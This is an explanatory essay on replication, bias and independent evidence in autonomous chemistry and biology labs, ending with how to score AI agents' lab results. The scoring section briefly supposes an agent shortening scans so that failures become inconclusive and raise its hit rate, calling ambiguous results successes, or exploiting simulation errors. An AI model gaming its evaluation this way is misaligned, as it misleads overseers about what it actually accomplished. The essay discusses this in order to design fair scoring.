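Averaging several replicates reduces random error because some results are too high and others too low. It does not reduce bias, an error that is the same every time. For example, refinement software that treats glass as background will overestimate the target's share of every glassy batch.

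Suppose each result equals the true value plus a shared bias b and an independent random error with standard deviation s. The average of n results is wrong by b plus the average of the random errors. The mean square of the second part is s²/n. The two parts don't interact on average, because the random part is zero on average, so the typical size of the total error is

root-mean-square error = √(b² + s²/n)

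If s is 6 percentage points and b is 5, the error is 7.8 points with one replicate, 5.8 with four and 5.2 with sixteen. Going from four replicates to sixteen quadruples the work and reduces the error by about 0.6 points, and no number of replicates can reduce it below 5. Halving the bias while keeping four replicates would reduce the error to 3.9 points.

The replicates also don't reveal the bias, because their scatter depends only on s. The uncertainty calculated from sixteen replicates would be 6/√16, or 1.5 points, but the typical error is 5.2 points. Automation can make the calculated uncertainty more misleading, because a precise robot reduces s, so its results agree more closely but may be no closer to the truth.

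Whether an error counts as bias depends on whether the replicates share its source. A furnace that runs 20 degrees too hot affects every batch made in it. Across ten laboratories, some furnaces will run hot and others cold, so much of the error averages out. A few batches from different laboratories can therefore be more informative than many from one.

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose software wrongly confirms 10 per cent of failed syntheses. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly confirming all three replicates of a failed synthesis is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. If the errors arise because the software always mistakes one particular phase for the target, the chance remains 10 per cent, because each new batch of that phase produces the same pattern and the software misreads it again.

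Real errors are usually a mixture of systematic and independent ones. Suppose 2 per cent of failed syntheses produce a phase that the software always misreads, and independent errors account for the rest of the 10 per cent false-positive rate. Three replicates would then all wrongly confirm about 2 per cent of failed syntheses, roughly twenty times as many as if all errors were independent. Nearly all of these false positives would come from that phase, so further replicates would barely help.

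Requiring three confirmations also rejects some real successes. If the software recognises 90 per cent of them in each test and its misses are independent, only 73 per cent will pass all three. When the tests disagree, a laboratory can investigate instead of recording a failure.

### Why the best run disappoints

When a laboratory runs many recipes and picks the one with the best result, it tends to pick a good recipe that also had good luck, so repeats of that recipe tend to give lower results. Suppose 20 recipes all have a true yield of 60 per cent, and random error has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The highest of the 20 results will be about 71 per cent on average, but repeats of that recipe will average 60 per cent.

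Usually some recipes really are better than others. Suppose their true yields average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the random error is again 6. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a recipe's true yield after one run is

50 + [8²/(8² + 6²)] × (measured yield − 50)

The fraction is 0.64, so a measured yield of 80 per cent suggests a true yield of about 69. With a random error of only 1 point, the fraction would be 0.98 and the estimate would be almost 80. A laboratory therefore needs to know its random error to judge how much to trust its best run. It can estimate that error by repeating one ordinary recipe throughout the campaign, which would also reveal any gradual drift in the equipment.

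Results from similar recipes can also help. SynAgent's best lithium cobalt oxide film was only slightly better than the one grown 10 °C cooler, so chance may partly explain why that exact temperature came out best. The broader finding that films grow well in this range is more reliable, because the neighbouring results support one another.

Selection is less of a concern when an experiment works at the first attempt. In August 2026, Google's research system Co-Scientist adapted recipes for three single-layer semiconductors (MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂) to one laboratory's equipment. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* that all three grew at the first attempt. Haozhe Wang of Duke University, whose group worked with Google, told 孙滔 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, that students had expected months more of trial and error.

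The result is impressive partly because published recipes leave out so much. Correa, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?*, examined 475 papers on growing MoS₂ from vapour. The ingredients sit in small containers inside a heated tube, and the distance between the containers affects how the vapours mix. Only 24 per cent of the papers gave this distance, and 27 per cent gave the tube's dimensions. In a preliminary search, they found just one publication that thoroughly assessed whether the growth process was reproducible. They also found that only 2 per cent of papers on a standard method for making gold nanoparticles reported the number of replicates. The review measured only what papers reported, so some groups may have repeated their work without saying so, and how often the recipes fail remains unknown from these figures.

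Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* adds that AI models lack the practical skills that scientists build up over years and struggle to put into words. Giving Co-Scientist details of the actual equipment may have partly filled this gap. But a recipe tailored to one furnace may need changes before it works in another.

The three successes are single attempts at three different materials, not replicates of one result, so they do not show how often any of the recipes would work again. They are better evidence about Co-Scientist's ability to write recipes, but the sample is small. A system that succeeded only 37 per cent of the time would still get three out of three about 5 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the researchers did not leave out failed attempts at other materials.

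Co-Scientist's work on MXenes, a family of layered carbides and nitrides, involved a longer search. 孙滔 reports that the system generated more than 200 recipes and that the researchers saw the target's characteristic peaks after about 25 experiments. If each failed experiment had a 5 per cent chance of producing a misleading peak, 25 failures would have a 72 per cent chance of producing at least one. The actual chance may be much lower, but replication is more important for a peak found after a long search than for one found at the first attempt.

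Schmidgall and colleagues say further experiments are needed to confirm the atomic structure, and 孙滔 lists repeat experiments among the work still to do. Zhang Jiaheng, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, told 孙滔 that one next step was to turn single successes into a stable success rate.

### Dividing the robot's time

One objection to replication is that it wastes robot time. During a search, a laboratory often learns more from trying a new recipe than from repeating an old one, and results from similar recipes already act as partial replicates. Running every experiment three times would cut the number of recipes tested to a third, and most of the repeats would go to recipes that aren't useful.

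A better plan is to try most recipes once and repeat only the most promising. In the earlier example, true yields averaged 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the random error was 6 points. If a laboratory uses 100 runs to try 100 recipes once each, the best measured yield will average about 75 per cent, but that recipe's true yield will average about 66. If it instead uses the 100 runs to try 80 recipes once and repeat the top five four more times each, then chooses using all the results, the winner's true yield will average about 68.

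The winner's measured yield will still be a little too high, because the laboratory used the repeats to choose the winner. One or two more runs after the choice would give a fair estimate, as long as the laboratory reports them separately from the earlier results.

The larger the random error is compared with the differences between recipes, the more of the budget should go to repeating the leading candidates rather than testing new ones. A laboratory that only needs to know whether a product passes a threshold can concentrate its repeats on results near that threshold. If the threshold is 50 per cent and the random error is 6 percentage points, a reading of 52 per cent needs repeating much more than a reading of 85 per cent.

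Running replicates can take little time. ScatterLab took about 17 minutes per cycle, so its 56 experiments took about 16 hours of running time. Bringing experiments 41 and 56 up to five runs each would have taken seven more cycles, or about two hours. The robot produced its last result at 7:22 in the morning and the synchrotron time ended at 8:00, so the team could not have fit these runs in at the end. Anker and colleagues wanted to show that the robot could find its targets, so it was reasonable to use the time for searching. A team that also wanted to publish a dependable recipe would have needed to reserve those two hours in advance.

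Even for the best candidate, repeating runs on the same robot eventually becomes a poor use of time. If the random error is 6 points and the bias is 5, the bias accounts for most of the squared error from the second replicate onwards. The laboratory would then gain more from calibrating its instrument or sending the recipe to another laboratory.

For some claims, even a second run can add little evidence. The ordered and disordered forms of the tin pyrochlore have almost identical diffraction patterns, so measuring a fresh batch in the same way would give almost no evidence about which form the laboratory had made.

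## When different measurements count as independent evidence

A second kind of measurement can distinguish structures that more diffraction scans cannot, but only if it would give different results for them. When X-rays fail to distinguish two metals, as in the tin pyrochlores, chemists often turn to neutrons, which scatter from nuclei instead of electrons. But tin and antimony also scatter neutrons with similar strength (their scattering lengths are about 6.2 and 5.6 femtometres). The same kind of estimate used earlier for X-rays, again leaving out oxygen, gives a peak from the ordering of these two metals about 0.05 per cent as strong as a peak in which all the metals scatter in step.

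Neutrons might still reveal small shifts in the oxygen atoms. Solid-state nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) would be a more direct test, because the signal from a tin nucleus depends on the atoms around it. In an ordered crystal, the tin atoms have one or a few kinds of surroundings, so they should give a few narrow signals, while random mixing would spread the signals out.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

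Suppose one in five of a laboratory's targets really forms, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The diffraction data are ten times more probable if the target formed, and the result of a second measurement is five times more probable. If the errors of the two methods are independent, Bayes' rule gives

(1/4) × 10 × 5 = 12.5

or a probability of about 93 per cent. Now suppose the second method gives the same result for the target and its rival. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds are

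(1/4) × 10 × 1 = 2.5

or about 71 per cent. In both cases the laboratory could truthfully report that two instruments agreed with the target.

Two measurements count as independent evidence only if their errors are independent given the truth. Good methods usually agree because they respond to what is in the sample, and that agreement is not a problem. The evidence is weaker when failed syntheses that pass one method are more likely than other failures to pass the second. Suppose the second method passes 90 per cent of real targets and 18 per cent of failures, which gives the ratio of 5. If it passes 45 per cent of the failures that diffraction has already passed, the correct ratio is 2, and the probability is 83 per cent instead of 93.

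### What each method adds to diffraction

| Method | What it can add | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Elemental analysis | The proportions of the elements | Usually averages over the whole sample; says nothing about arrangement |
| Electron microscopy with an X-ray detector | The composition and shape of individual grains | Covers few grains, which may not be typical |
| Electron diffraction | A pattern from one tiny crystal, without the overlapping peaks of a powder | Electrons scatter several times, which distorts the peak heights; the beam can damage the crystal |
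| Neutron diffraction | Positions of light atoms; contrast between some elements that look alike to X-rays | Needs a reactor or accelerator and a larger sample; some pairs of elements still look alike |
| Pair distribution function | Distances between nearby atoms, even in glass or very small crystals | Usually comes from X-ray scattering too, so similar elements remain hard to separate |
| Solid-state NMR | The surroundings of particular elements and the number of distinct sites | Only some nuclei give usable signals; magnetic ions such as nickel can blur them |
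| Property measurement | Whether the material does what its designers wanted | Several structures may share the property, or an impurity may produce it |

Elemental analysis often adds little to diffraction when the sample is a mixture. Its likelihood ratio is often close to 1, because unreacted powders can have the same overall composition as the target. Purifying the sample first would solve the problem, but Leeman and colleagues note that chemists often cannot dissolve or otherwise remove individual components of an oxide mixture.

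The same difficulty applies to the A-Lab's CaNi(PO₃)₄, whose pattern is almost identical to that of a nickel phosphate without calcium. Calcium went into the crucible, so a bulk measurement would probably find it whichever phosphate had formed. An electron microscope with an X-ray detector would be better because it could show whether the same grains contain calcium and nickel in equal numbers.

### Four structures for one pigment

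*Ambiguous structure determination from powder data* (Schlesinger, Fitterer and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice among four possible structures for 4,11-difluoroquinacridone, a relative of pigments used in some paints and plastics. The compound crystallises poorly, and its powder pattern has only about nine sharp peaks and 15 broad ones. The researchers could not reliably work out the unit cell from so few peaks, so they fitted about 21 million random structures to the whole pattern. Sorting and refinement left the four models, labelled A to D.

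All four crystal structures made chemical sense. The molecules had reasonable shapes, spacings and hydrogen bonds, and the standard automatic check for published crystal structures raised only one significant warning, that A might have more symmetry than its description allowed. But the molecules were packed differently. In A and B, each molecule bonds to four neighbours in a criss-cross pattern, while the molecules in C form chains and those in D form a criss-cross pattern of pairs.

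The patterns matched because the models shared the features that produce the strongest peaks. In all of them, flat molecules stack about 3.46 ångströms apart in parallel columns and tilt at nearly the same angle, and the columns are similarly spaced. The models differ mainly in how the molecules in neighbouring columns are oriented.

Schlesinger and colleagues then used six methods to choose among the models: careful Rietveld refinement, pair distribution functions, colour, two kinds of energy calculation, and NMR. The table shows the main results.

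| Evidence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwp of the powder fit | 5.2% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| Misfit to the pair distribution function, room temperature | 28.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 29.0% |
| Misfit to the pair distribution function, −100 °C | 30.5% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Energy above the lowest, quantum calculation (kJ/mol) | 0 | 0.1 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Number of NMR signals fits the model's symmetry | No | Yes | Yes | No |
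| Orange colour fits the packing | Yes | Yes | No | No known example |

Model A fitted the powder pattern best, but it had 158 adjustable parameters, while Model B had 104. The ranking also depended on the refinement procedure, since B had fitted better than A in an earlier automatic refinement.

The pair distribution function is a mathematical transformation of the scattering pattern, and Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that in principle it contains the same information. It could still help, because it makes local arrangements easier to examine and because the team collected new data for it at a synchrotron. At room temperature it did not separate A, B and C at all, but the cold measurement favoured A and B.

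NMR gave the clearest evidence against A. The number of carbon signals indicated that the two halves of each molecule are equivalent, as they are in B and C but not in A or D. One pair of peaks, at 150.0 and 151.3 parts per million, could have meant that the halves differed. But when Schlesinger and colleagues ran another experiment that removed the influence of the neighbouring fluorine atoms, the pair merged into a single peak, showing that fluorine had split the signal and that the two carbon atoms were equivalent.

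The same NMR data were much less useful for distinguishing the four models when the team compared the calculated position of each carbon signal with the measured one. The typical error was between 2.28 and 2.39 parts per million for all four. The calculations also used unit cells from the powder refinements, so this comparison was not fully independent of diffraction.

Both kinds of energy calculation counted against C and D. The simpler kind, which uses approximate formulas for the forces between atoms, also favoured B over A, by 7.7 kJ/mol. The quantum calculations could not distinguish A from B, because A turned into B when the software relaxed its atoms and unit cell. These calculations are prior knowledge, as they would give the same answer if nobody had made the pigment. Without the calculations, the number of NMR signals leaves B and C as candidates, and the colour, the cold measurement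 and the powder fit all favour B. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that B is probably correct, perhaps with some disorder.

### Robots that need two passes

Molecular chemists routinely combine mass spectrometry, which measures how heavy a molecule is, with NMR. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the University of Liverpool that automated this practice. Wheeled robots carried samples from a synthesis machine to a mass spectrometer and a small NMR instrument elsewhere in the laboratory. Software graded each result pass or fail, and a reaction went forward only if it passed both.

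In one campaign the laboratory tried to make six ureas and thioureas, common building blocks in drug chemistry, and five passed. The robots repeated those five reactions on a larger scale, and all five gave the expected product again. The laboratory then used the products in further reactions.

A second campaign looked for metal–organic assemblies that could hold a smaller molecule inside. The team calculated 1,110 possible mass signals for 110 assemblies rather than specifying one product. This made a chance match likely, so the software required at least two matching signals from the same assembly. For NMR, it looked for the simple spectrum expected from a symmetrical product. Each test alone let through false positives. If each test had passed a fifth of failures and their errors were independent, 18 failed combinations would have produced between three and four false hits with one test,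 but fewer than one with both.

Two of the 18 combinations passed both tests, and both turned out to be known types of assembly. The laboratory made each one six more times, checked that the results matched, and then tested them with six possible guest molecules. Three of the guests bound to one assembly, and none bound to the other.

The laboratory's one clear misidentification came after it stopped using NMR as a second test. At the last stage of the drug-chemistry campaign, the NMR spectra were too crowded for the software to interpret, so it judged the products by mass spectrometry alone. One product, compound 13, had folded and bonded to itself. This changed its structure but not its mass, so the software passed it. Chemists noticed the problem in the NMR data, which the robots had recorded but the software had not used, and single-crystal X-ray diffraction confirmed the new structure.

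Restoring the automated NMR test might not have caught compound 13, though. At the earlier stages, that test mainly checked whether the spectrum differed from that of the starting materials, and the folded product's spectrum would have differed too. The software would have needed a more specific test to use the information in the spectrum.

### A robot's discovery with the wrong structure

An earlier robot could take three kinds of measurement and still contributed to a published mistake. Granda, Donina and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling an organic synthesis robot with machine learning*, equipped the robot with NMR, infrared spectroscopy and mass spectrometry. It explored 969 possible combinations of 18 starting materials. Software compared the NMR and infrared spectra before and after mixing and classified each mixture as reactive or not, with 86 per cent accuracy. Chemists then repeated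 promising reactions by hand and reported four new ones.

In June 2019, Granda and colleagues' *Author Correction* stated that they had misidentified one of the four products, compound 22. The corrected article gives it a different structure, made of several fused rings. The robot's finding that the chemicals reacted may still have been correct, since its classifier did not identify what they formed. Agreement between NMR and infrared data about whether a reaction happened is not evidence for one product over another.

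Compound 22 also had less structural evidence than the others. Granda and colleagues describe detailed two-dimensional NMR for one of the other products and X-ray structures for two, but for compound 22 they emphasise mass. The measured mass agrees very closely with the value calculated for the corrected structure, to within 2.4 parts per million, but any other arrangement of the same atoms would have the same mass.

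### Infrared and magnetic resonance together

Rowlands, Jonsson and colleagues (2025) measured how much a second technique helps distinguish molecules of equal mass. In *Towards automatically verifying chemical structures*, they paired each of 42 drug-like molecules with similar but incorrect structures, making 99 pairs. They used infrared spectroscopy, which records how bonds vibrate, and NMR data that reflected the surroundings of each hydrogen atom. Software scored how well each candidate's predicted spectrum matched the measured one, and left a pair unsolved if its two scores were too close.

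| Share of verdicts required to be correct | Pairs unsolved, one method | Pairs unsolved, both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27–49% | 0–15% |
| 95% | 39–70% | 15–30% |

The ranges cover different programs and levels of calculation. As a control, Rowlands and colleagues combined two infrared scores, or two NMR scores, from different programs, and the results did not improve. This supports the view that the gain came from new information and not just from averaging. A second program applied to the same spectrum seems to have repeated many of the first program's mistakes.

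To combine the methods, the team converted each candidate's rank r among N candidates to a number between 0 and 1:

p = (N − r) / (N − 1)

They then averaged the NMR and infrared scores. In a test with 23 candidates for one molecule, the correct structure ranked third by both methods, so it scored 20/22, or 0.909, on each. The top candidate by each method ranked seventh by the other and averaged 0.864. The correct structure therefore ranked first overall, although neither method had put it first.

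That example involves one molecule, and the larger test always included the correct structure in the pair. If a laboratory's true product were missing from the list, using both methods would not help identify it, because every candidate would be wrong. The infrared score and one of the NMR scores also relied on quantum-chemical calculations for the same candidate molecules, so a wrong assumption about a molecule's shape could affect both.

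### Hidden dependences

The most basic error that two measurements can share is a problem with the sample itself. Dai and colleagues' synthesis machine divided a portion of each reaction mixture between the two instruments. This is efficient, but a contaminant or a wrong label would affect both results.

Suppose that in one of every 50 failed syntheses, somebody swaps the vial for one that contains the real target. Every instrument will then correctly identify the target in the wrong vial. Even if the instruments never err, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 50, however many the laboratory uses. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the probability that the synthesis succeeded cannot rise above 93 per cent. Only a fresh sample, with its identity tracked separately, can raise that limit.

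A shared reference database can have a similar effect. The Crystallography Open Database includes B, the structure that Schlesinger and colleagues favour for the pigment, and three structures they consider wrong, which carry warning notes. But the chemical name in B's entry also includes the words "wrong structural model A". Software that relied on the name would reject B, and software that ignored all the text could accept any of the four. If a laboratory used one faulty entry to simulate both a diffraction pattern and an NMR spectrum, both simulations could contain the same error.

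The warnings also need careful reading. The Crystallography Open Database entry for A describes the model as agreeing with the NMR data. This is accurate for the signal positions, but the main evidence against A was the number of signals.

AI can also make measurements dependent when one model interprets the data from every instrument. *Automated Structure Elucidation at Human-Level Accuracy via a Multimodal Multitask Language Model* describes a model that suggests a molecular structure from NMR and infrared spectra together, with its first suggestion correct up to 96 per cent of the time. Combining the spectra is sensible if the aim is the best single answer, but that answer is only one piece of evidence. The laboratory cannot present it as an NMR identification confirmed by infrared, because the model may have relied almost entirely on one spectrum. Running the model on each spectrum separately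 would show how much each contributes, although both results could still share biases from the model's training.

Separate agents do not remove the problem if they run on the same model. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a synchrotron experiment run by a team of agents built on Claude Code, with different agents collecting the data, analysing them and choosing where to measure next. The researchers also used a Claude model to audit the team's messages, and checked parts of that audit with human annotators and two OpenAI models, because rewording the prompts to one model might not reveal its biases. The audit covered who made and corrected decisions, not whether the X-ray analysis was right, but a laboratory could check its interpretations of spectra in the same way. Models from different companies may still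 share some errors, because their training data include much of the same literature.

Another safeguard extends the idea behind the free R factor by keeping a whole measurement out of the model-building. *De novo crystal structure determination (2025)* describes how a team worked out the structure of an organic salt from chlorine NMR and powder diffraction, and reserved carbon and nitrogen NMR for checking it.

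### When the measurements disagree

A conflict between measurement methods can mean that an instrument or its software is wrong, or that none of the current hypotheses is right. Combining the results into one number hides both possibilities. If diffraction favours the target by ten to one and NMR favours its rival by ten to one, the two ratios multiply to 1, the same as if neither method had favoured either candidate.

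Adding a third hypothesis can change the conclusion. Suppose the laboratory assigns prior probabilities of 45 per cent to the target, 45 per cent to the rival and 10 per cent to a mixture of the two. The target alone would give the observed diffraction result half the time and the observed NMR result 5 per cent of the time. The rival alone would give the diffraction result 5 per cent of the time and the NMR result half the time. A mixture would give each result half the time. If the errors are independent, the probability of a mixture rises to 53 per cent, and the probabilities of the target and the rival fall to about 24 per cent each.

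When two instruments disagree, the laboratory should first check whether they measured the same thing. The microscope images may show a few unusual grains, or NMR may have detected glass, which contributes no sharp diffraction peaks. Measuring the same portion of powder with both methods can settle this. If the conflict remains, the laboratory should next make a measurement for which the competing explanations predict different results, as in Schlesinger and colleagues' fluorine experiment.

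Conflicts between measurements sometimes remain unresolved. One of the Liverpool laboratory's mixtures gave a promising NMR spectrum, but none of the expected masses appeared, so the software rejected it under the two-pass rule. Dai and colleagues later tried and failed to grow crystals of the product for X-ray diffraction, and they still do not know its full structure. The rule prevented a false claim, but a possible discovery would have been lost if the laboratory had not saved the data.

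Deciding after the fact which instrument to believe is risky. Suppose each of three independent methods wrongly passes 10 per cent of failures. If all three must pass, only 0.1 per cent of failures get through. If two are enough, 2.8 per cent do. A laboratory that can always find a reason to dismiss the methods that disagree effectively needs only one pass, and 27 per cent of failures get through. The laboratory can avoid this by choosing its rule before seeing the results, and it should record any conflict the rule cannot resolve as inconclusive.

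### When another measurement is worth the cost

Another measurement is worth making if its result could change what the laboratory does next and a mistake would be serious enough. Suppose diffraction has raised the probability that the material is the target to 71 per cent, and continuing with the wrong material would waste 100 hours. The expected loss from continuing is about 29 hours. A second method takes 5 hours and, as in the earlier example, passes 90 per cent of real targets and 18 per cent of failures. If abandoning a real target also loses 100 hours, the expected loss with the second method is about 17 hours, including the time to run it.

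If a mistake wastes only 10 hours, the expected loss is about 3 hours without the second method and 6 with it. A search that tests hundreds of recipes that take little time to try can therefore often rely on diffraction alone and save other methods for its best candidates. Rowlands and colleagues similarly say that how many pairs their threshold should leave unsolved depends on how much harm a wrong structure would do and how much time is available for manual checks.

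Quick measurements that use little material can come first if they distinguish the candidates. An infrared spectrum takes little time and less than a milligram of material, whereas carbon NMR takes longer and could hold up a fast laboratory. Mobile robots can make a second modality cheaper by taking samples to instruments that people already use, so the laboratory does not need to buy a dedicated set. However, Dai and colleagues needed more than a year of development and debugging before their system was stable enough for these experiments.

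A claim about a new material justifies more expense than a step in a search, especially when diffraction has not settled what the material is, as with four of the A-Lab's compounds. But the most expensive instrument may not be the most useful. For CaNi(PO₃)₄, the doubt is about which elements are in the grains, so an afternoon at an electron microscope could reveal more than a long synchrotron scan.

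## How to score an agent on laboratory results

Developers usually sum up an agent's laboratory results as a hit rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. A reader can't tell from the hit rate alone what counted as an attempt or a success, how hard the targets were, or how well a person or a simple rule would have done.

How a scorer counts inconclusive results can by itself shift the success rate by several percentage points. In the corrected A-Lab record, the team confirmed 36 of 57 targets and found 4 inconclusive. The automated run failed to make the other 17.

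| Treatment of the four inconclusive targets | Calculation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 36/57 | 63% |
| Leave them out | 36/53 | 68% |
| Count them as successes | 40/57 | 70% |

A laboratory that publishes its counts of successes, failures and inconclusive results lets readers work out whichever rate they prefer. How the scorer treats inconclusive results matters more if the agent can influence which results are inconclusive. Suppose the agent shortened its scans, so that 10 of the 17 failures became too noisy to classify. If the scorer left out inconclusive results, the hit rate would rise to 36 out of 43, or 84 per cent, even though the agent had made nothing more. Counting inconclusive results as failures removes the incentive to produce them, but it encourages the agent to call an ambiguous pattern a success, since doing so can't lower its score.

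A penalty for false confirmations deals with both problems. Suppose an agent gains one point for a correct confirmation, gains nothing for an inconclusive verdict or a failure, and loses c points for a wrong confirmation. If it thinks the target formed with probability p, confirming is worth

p − c(1 − p)

points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 4, the agent should confirm only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. An agent that confirms 40 targets and gets 30 right scores 30 − 40 = −10. One that confirms 30 and gets 28 right scores 28 − 8 = 20, although its reported hit rate is lower. The scheme requires somebody other than the agent to find out which confirmations were wrong.

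### Thresholds and baselines in 240 syntheses

*What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* describes how chemists at the Paris company Altrove tested a language model's judgement of recipes. They planned 240 syntheses, heating the ingredients for each of eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions, which differed in temperature, heating time and atmosphere. They measured 233 products. The other seven samples fused to their crucibles, evaporated or went missing.

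Software fitted candidate phases from four structure databases, and a diffraction specialist checked every result against alternatives, much as the A-Lab's critics had asked. The measured purities are uncertain by 1 to 2 per cent, depending on the phase. But the team ran each combination of target and conditions only once, so the purities also include run-to-run variation that checking could not remove.

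The number of targets the chemists "made" depends on the purity they require.

| Share of target required in the best product | Targets that reached it |
|---|---|
| Any measurable amount | 8 of 8 |
| More than half | 6 of 8 |
| At least 90% | 5 of 8 |

The difficulty of the targets matters just as much, because a laboratory could improve its hit rate by choosing better-known materials. Three of the eight targets had no previously reported synthesis. One of those three reached 96 per cent purity, but the other two peaked at 41 and 27 per cent. Another target has a well-known disordered form and an unreported ordered one. The team could not reliably tell them apart by diffraction, so it measured the two together and left that material out when comparing known targets with new ones.

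The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw two recipes for the same target and chose the one it expected to give the purer product. It judged each pair in both orders and was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The team excluded 375 of the 3,170 pairs because the two purities were identical, which is fair because neither answer could be correct. An inconclusive synthesis differs from a tie because the target either formed or didn't, and only the evidence is missing. The team also scored pairs whose purities differed by less than the measurement uncertainty, so noise probably explains some of the model's mistakes.

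Most of the model's success seems to have come from favouring hotter recipes. It chose the hotter recipe in 72 per cent of the pairs whose peak temperatures differed. When the team hid the target and the starting powders, accuracy fell only to 68 per cent. Hiding the temperatures lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

The team also tried a rule with no chemistry in it, which ranked recipes by 1,000 times the peak temperature plus the total hours in the furnace. They replayed the experiments as a campaign that tested three recipes per round. On a measure that rewards finding good recipes early, the rule scored 0.570, the model 0.379 and a random order 0.261. On a measure of the whole ordering, the model scored 0.741 and the rule 0.715, a difference that could easily be chance. For one target, purity fell as the temperature rose, and the rule scored 0.22 on the ordering measure, worse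 than random, while the model scored 0.67. The model's knowledge was useful when the rule failed, which readers could not have learned from the 72 per cent accuracy figure alone.

### Counting protein binders

Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes how an internal research model designed minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, from one prompt and four follow-ups. Anthropic developed the prompts with the investment research firm Citrini Research. Teams at Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience tested 211 designs. InternetUA's *Шанс на порятунок. ШІ Claude за три дні розробив сотні тисяч білків* (2026) reports that the model generated 318,484 candidates for five toxins in 64 hours, and that 17 met the criteria for binding.

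| Denominator | Successes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All designs the model generated | 17 of 318,484 | 0.005% |
| All designs the laboratories tested | 17 of 211 | 8% |
| One group of designs, each for a single toxin | 11 of 60 | 18% |

The first rate is a poor measure of quality, because nobody tested most of the designs and generating another takes almost no effort. The 8 per cent figure describes the laboratory campaign as a whole. The 18 per cent figure is useful to someone planning similar single-toxin designs, but quoting it alone would omit the fact that none of the designs meant to bind several toxins qualified. The model chose 180 of the tested designs, and researchers later added 31 with its help, so a score for the model's independent choices should cover only the 180.

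According to InternetUA, a design counted as a success only if it bound consistently in both companies' tests, reached a set strength and showed no detectable binding to an unrelated human protein. Without this last test, a negative control, a protein that sticks to almost anything would look like a success. The companies made the proteins in different ways, so a faulty batch at one of them was unlikely to mislead both. Both measured binding by surface plasmon resonance, which tracks how tightly molecules attach and how fast they separate. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the results replicate across laboratories, but it doesn't confirm them with a second type of measurement.

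Attaching to a toxin is also a weaker result than neutralising it. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that the binders still need to be tested for activity and suitability as drugs.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a higher hit rate for an earlier Anthropic campaign, in which 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound their targets. The higher rate doesn't show that the earlier models were better designers, because the targets were different and the scorpion designs had to pass in two laboratories.

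Comparing results on a single target is more informative. For the protein RBX1, 28 of 90 Claude designs bound (31 per cent), compared with 9 of 245 entries in an open competition (4 per cent). Adaptyv Bio, which tested the designs, anonymised them and compared them with the competition entries on equal terms. The gap is too large to be due to chance. But an open competition may attract beginners as well as experts, so beating its average is weak evidence of expert skill.

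Horsman (2026) argues in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude's achievement was coordinating specialist programs that protein designers already use. Claude followed a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) full of advice on running a protein design campaign. The work used 12,500 hours on H100 processors, and Horsman estimates that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000. To measure what Claude added, Anthropic could give the same programs, instructions and computing time to a human designer and to a simple script. If the script did nearly as well, most of the credit would belong to the programs and the people who wrote the prompt.

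This campaign also had an inconclusive case, because the laboratory could not get interpretable measurements for one of the 16 targets. Claude produced binders for 14 of the other 15, a success rate of 93 per cent if the scorer leaves out the inconclusive target and 88 per cent if the scorer counts it as a failure. Leaving it out seems reasonable, provided the laboratory excluded it for poor measurements before seeing which designs had done well.

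### Evaluators that run real experiments

In November 2026 the company 律动造物 and a group of universities introduced AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), which has language models direct experiments in automated laboratories. 机器之心 reports that the first round covered 4,079 experiments at two sites. The tasks included matching an optical target, adjusting an acidity-sensitive formulation, and inferring a molecule's acidity from spectra. A common set of instructions and data formats connects the models to each site. The organisers keep the differences in equipment to test whether a model adapts.

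GPT-5.5 scored highest among the models that completed the laboratory evaluation, with 41.19 points out of 100. This total combines efficiency, safety, adaptability and the interpretation of several kinds of data, so it can hide a serious weakness. For example, no model achieved a complete pass in the optimisation tasks with safety limits, which would matter more than the total score to a laboratory deciding whether to let a model run unattended.

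The experiments took 46,626 minutes in total, or about 11 minutes each. The organisers chose the first tasks partly for their low cost and quick feedback, so the scores may not carry over to syntheses that take days and offer few chances to correct a mistake. Each site has a digital twin, a simulation in which the models can practise and which is then corrected using real measurements. Scores from the twin should be kept separate from scores on the real equipment, because a model could learn to exploit errors in the simulation.

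OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine biology experiments. 张 reports that OpenAI drew the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, and that the tasks include images of gels, bacterial colonies and cells. The agents don't run the experiments, so a good score is evidence only that they can interpret the data.

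OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. Cloning here means copying a piece of DNA, usually inside bacteria. The size of such a multiple depends on how efficient the original protocol was. Going from 10 bacterial colonies to 790 and from 1,000 to 79,000 are both 79-fold improvements, but the first might only repair a badly tuned protocol. A good baseline would be the best protocol an expert could develop with the same number of experiments.

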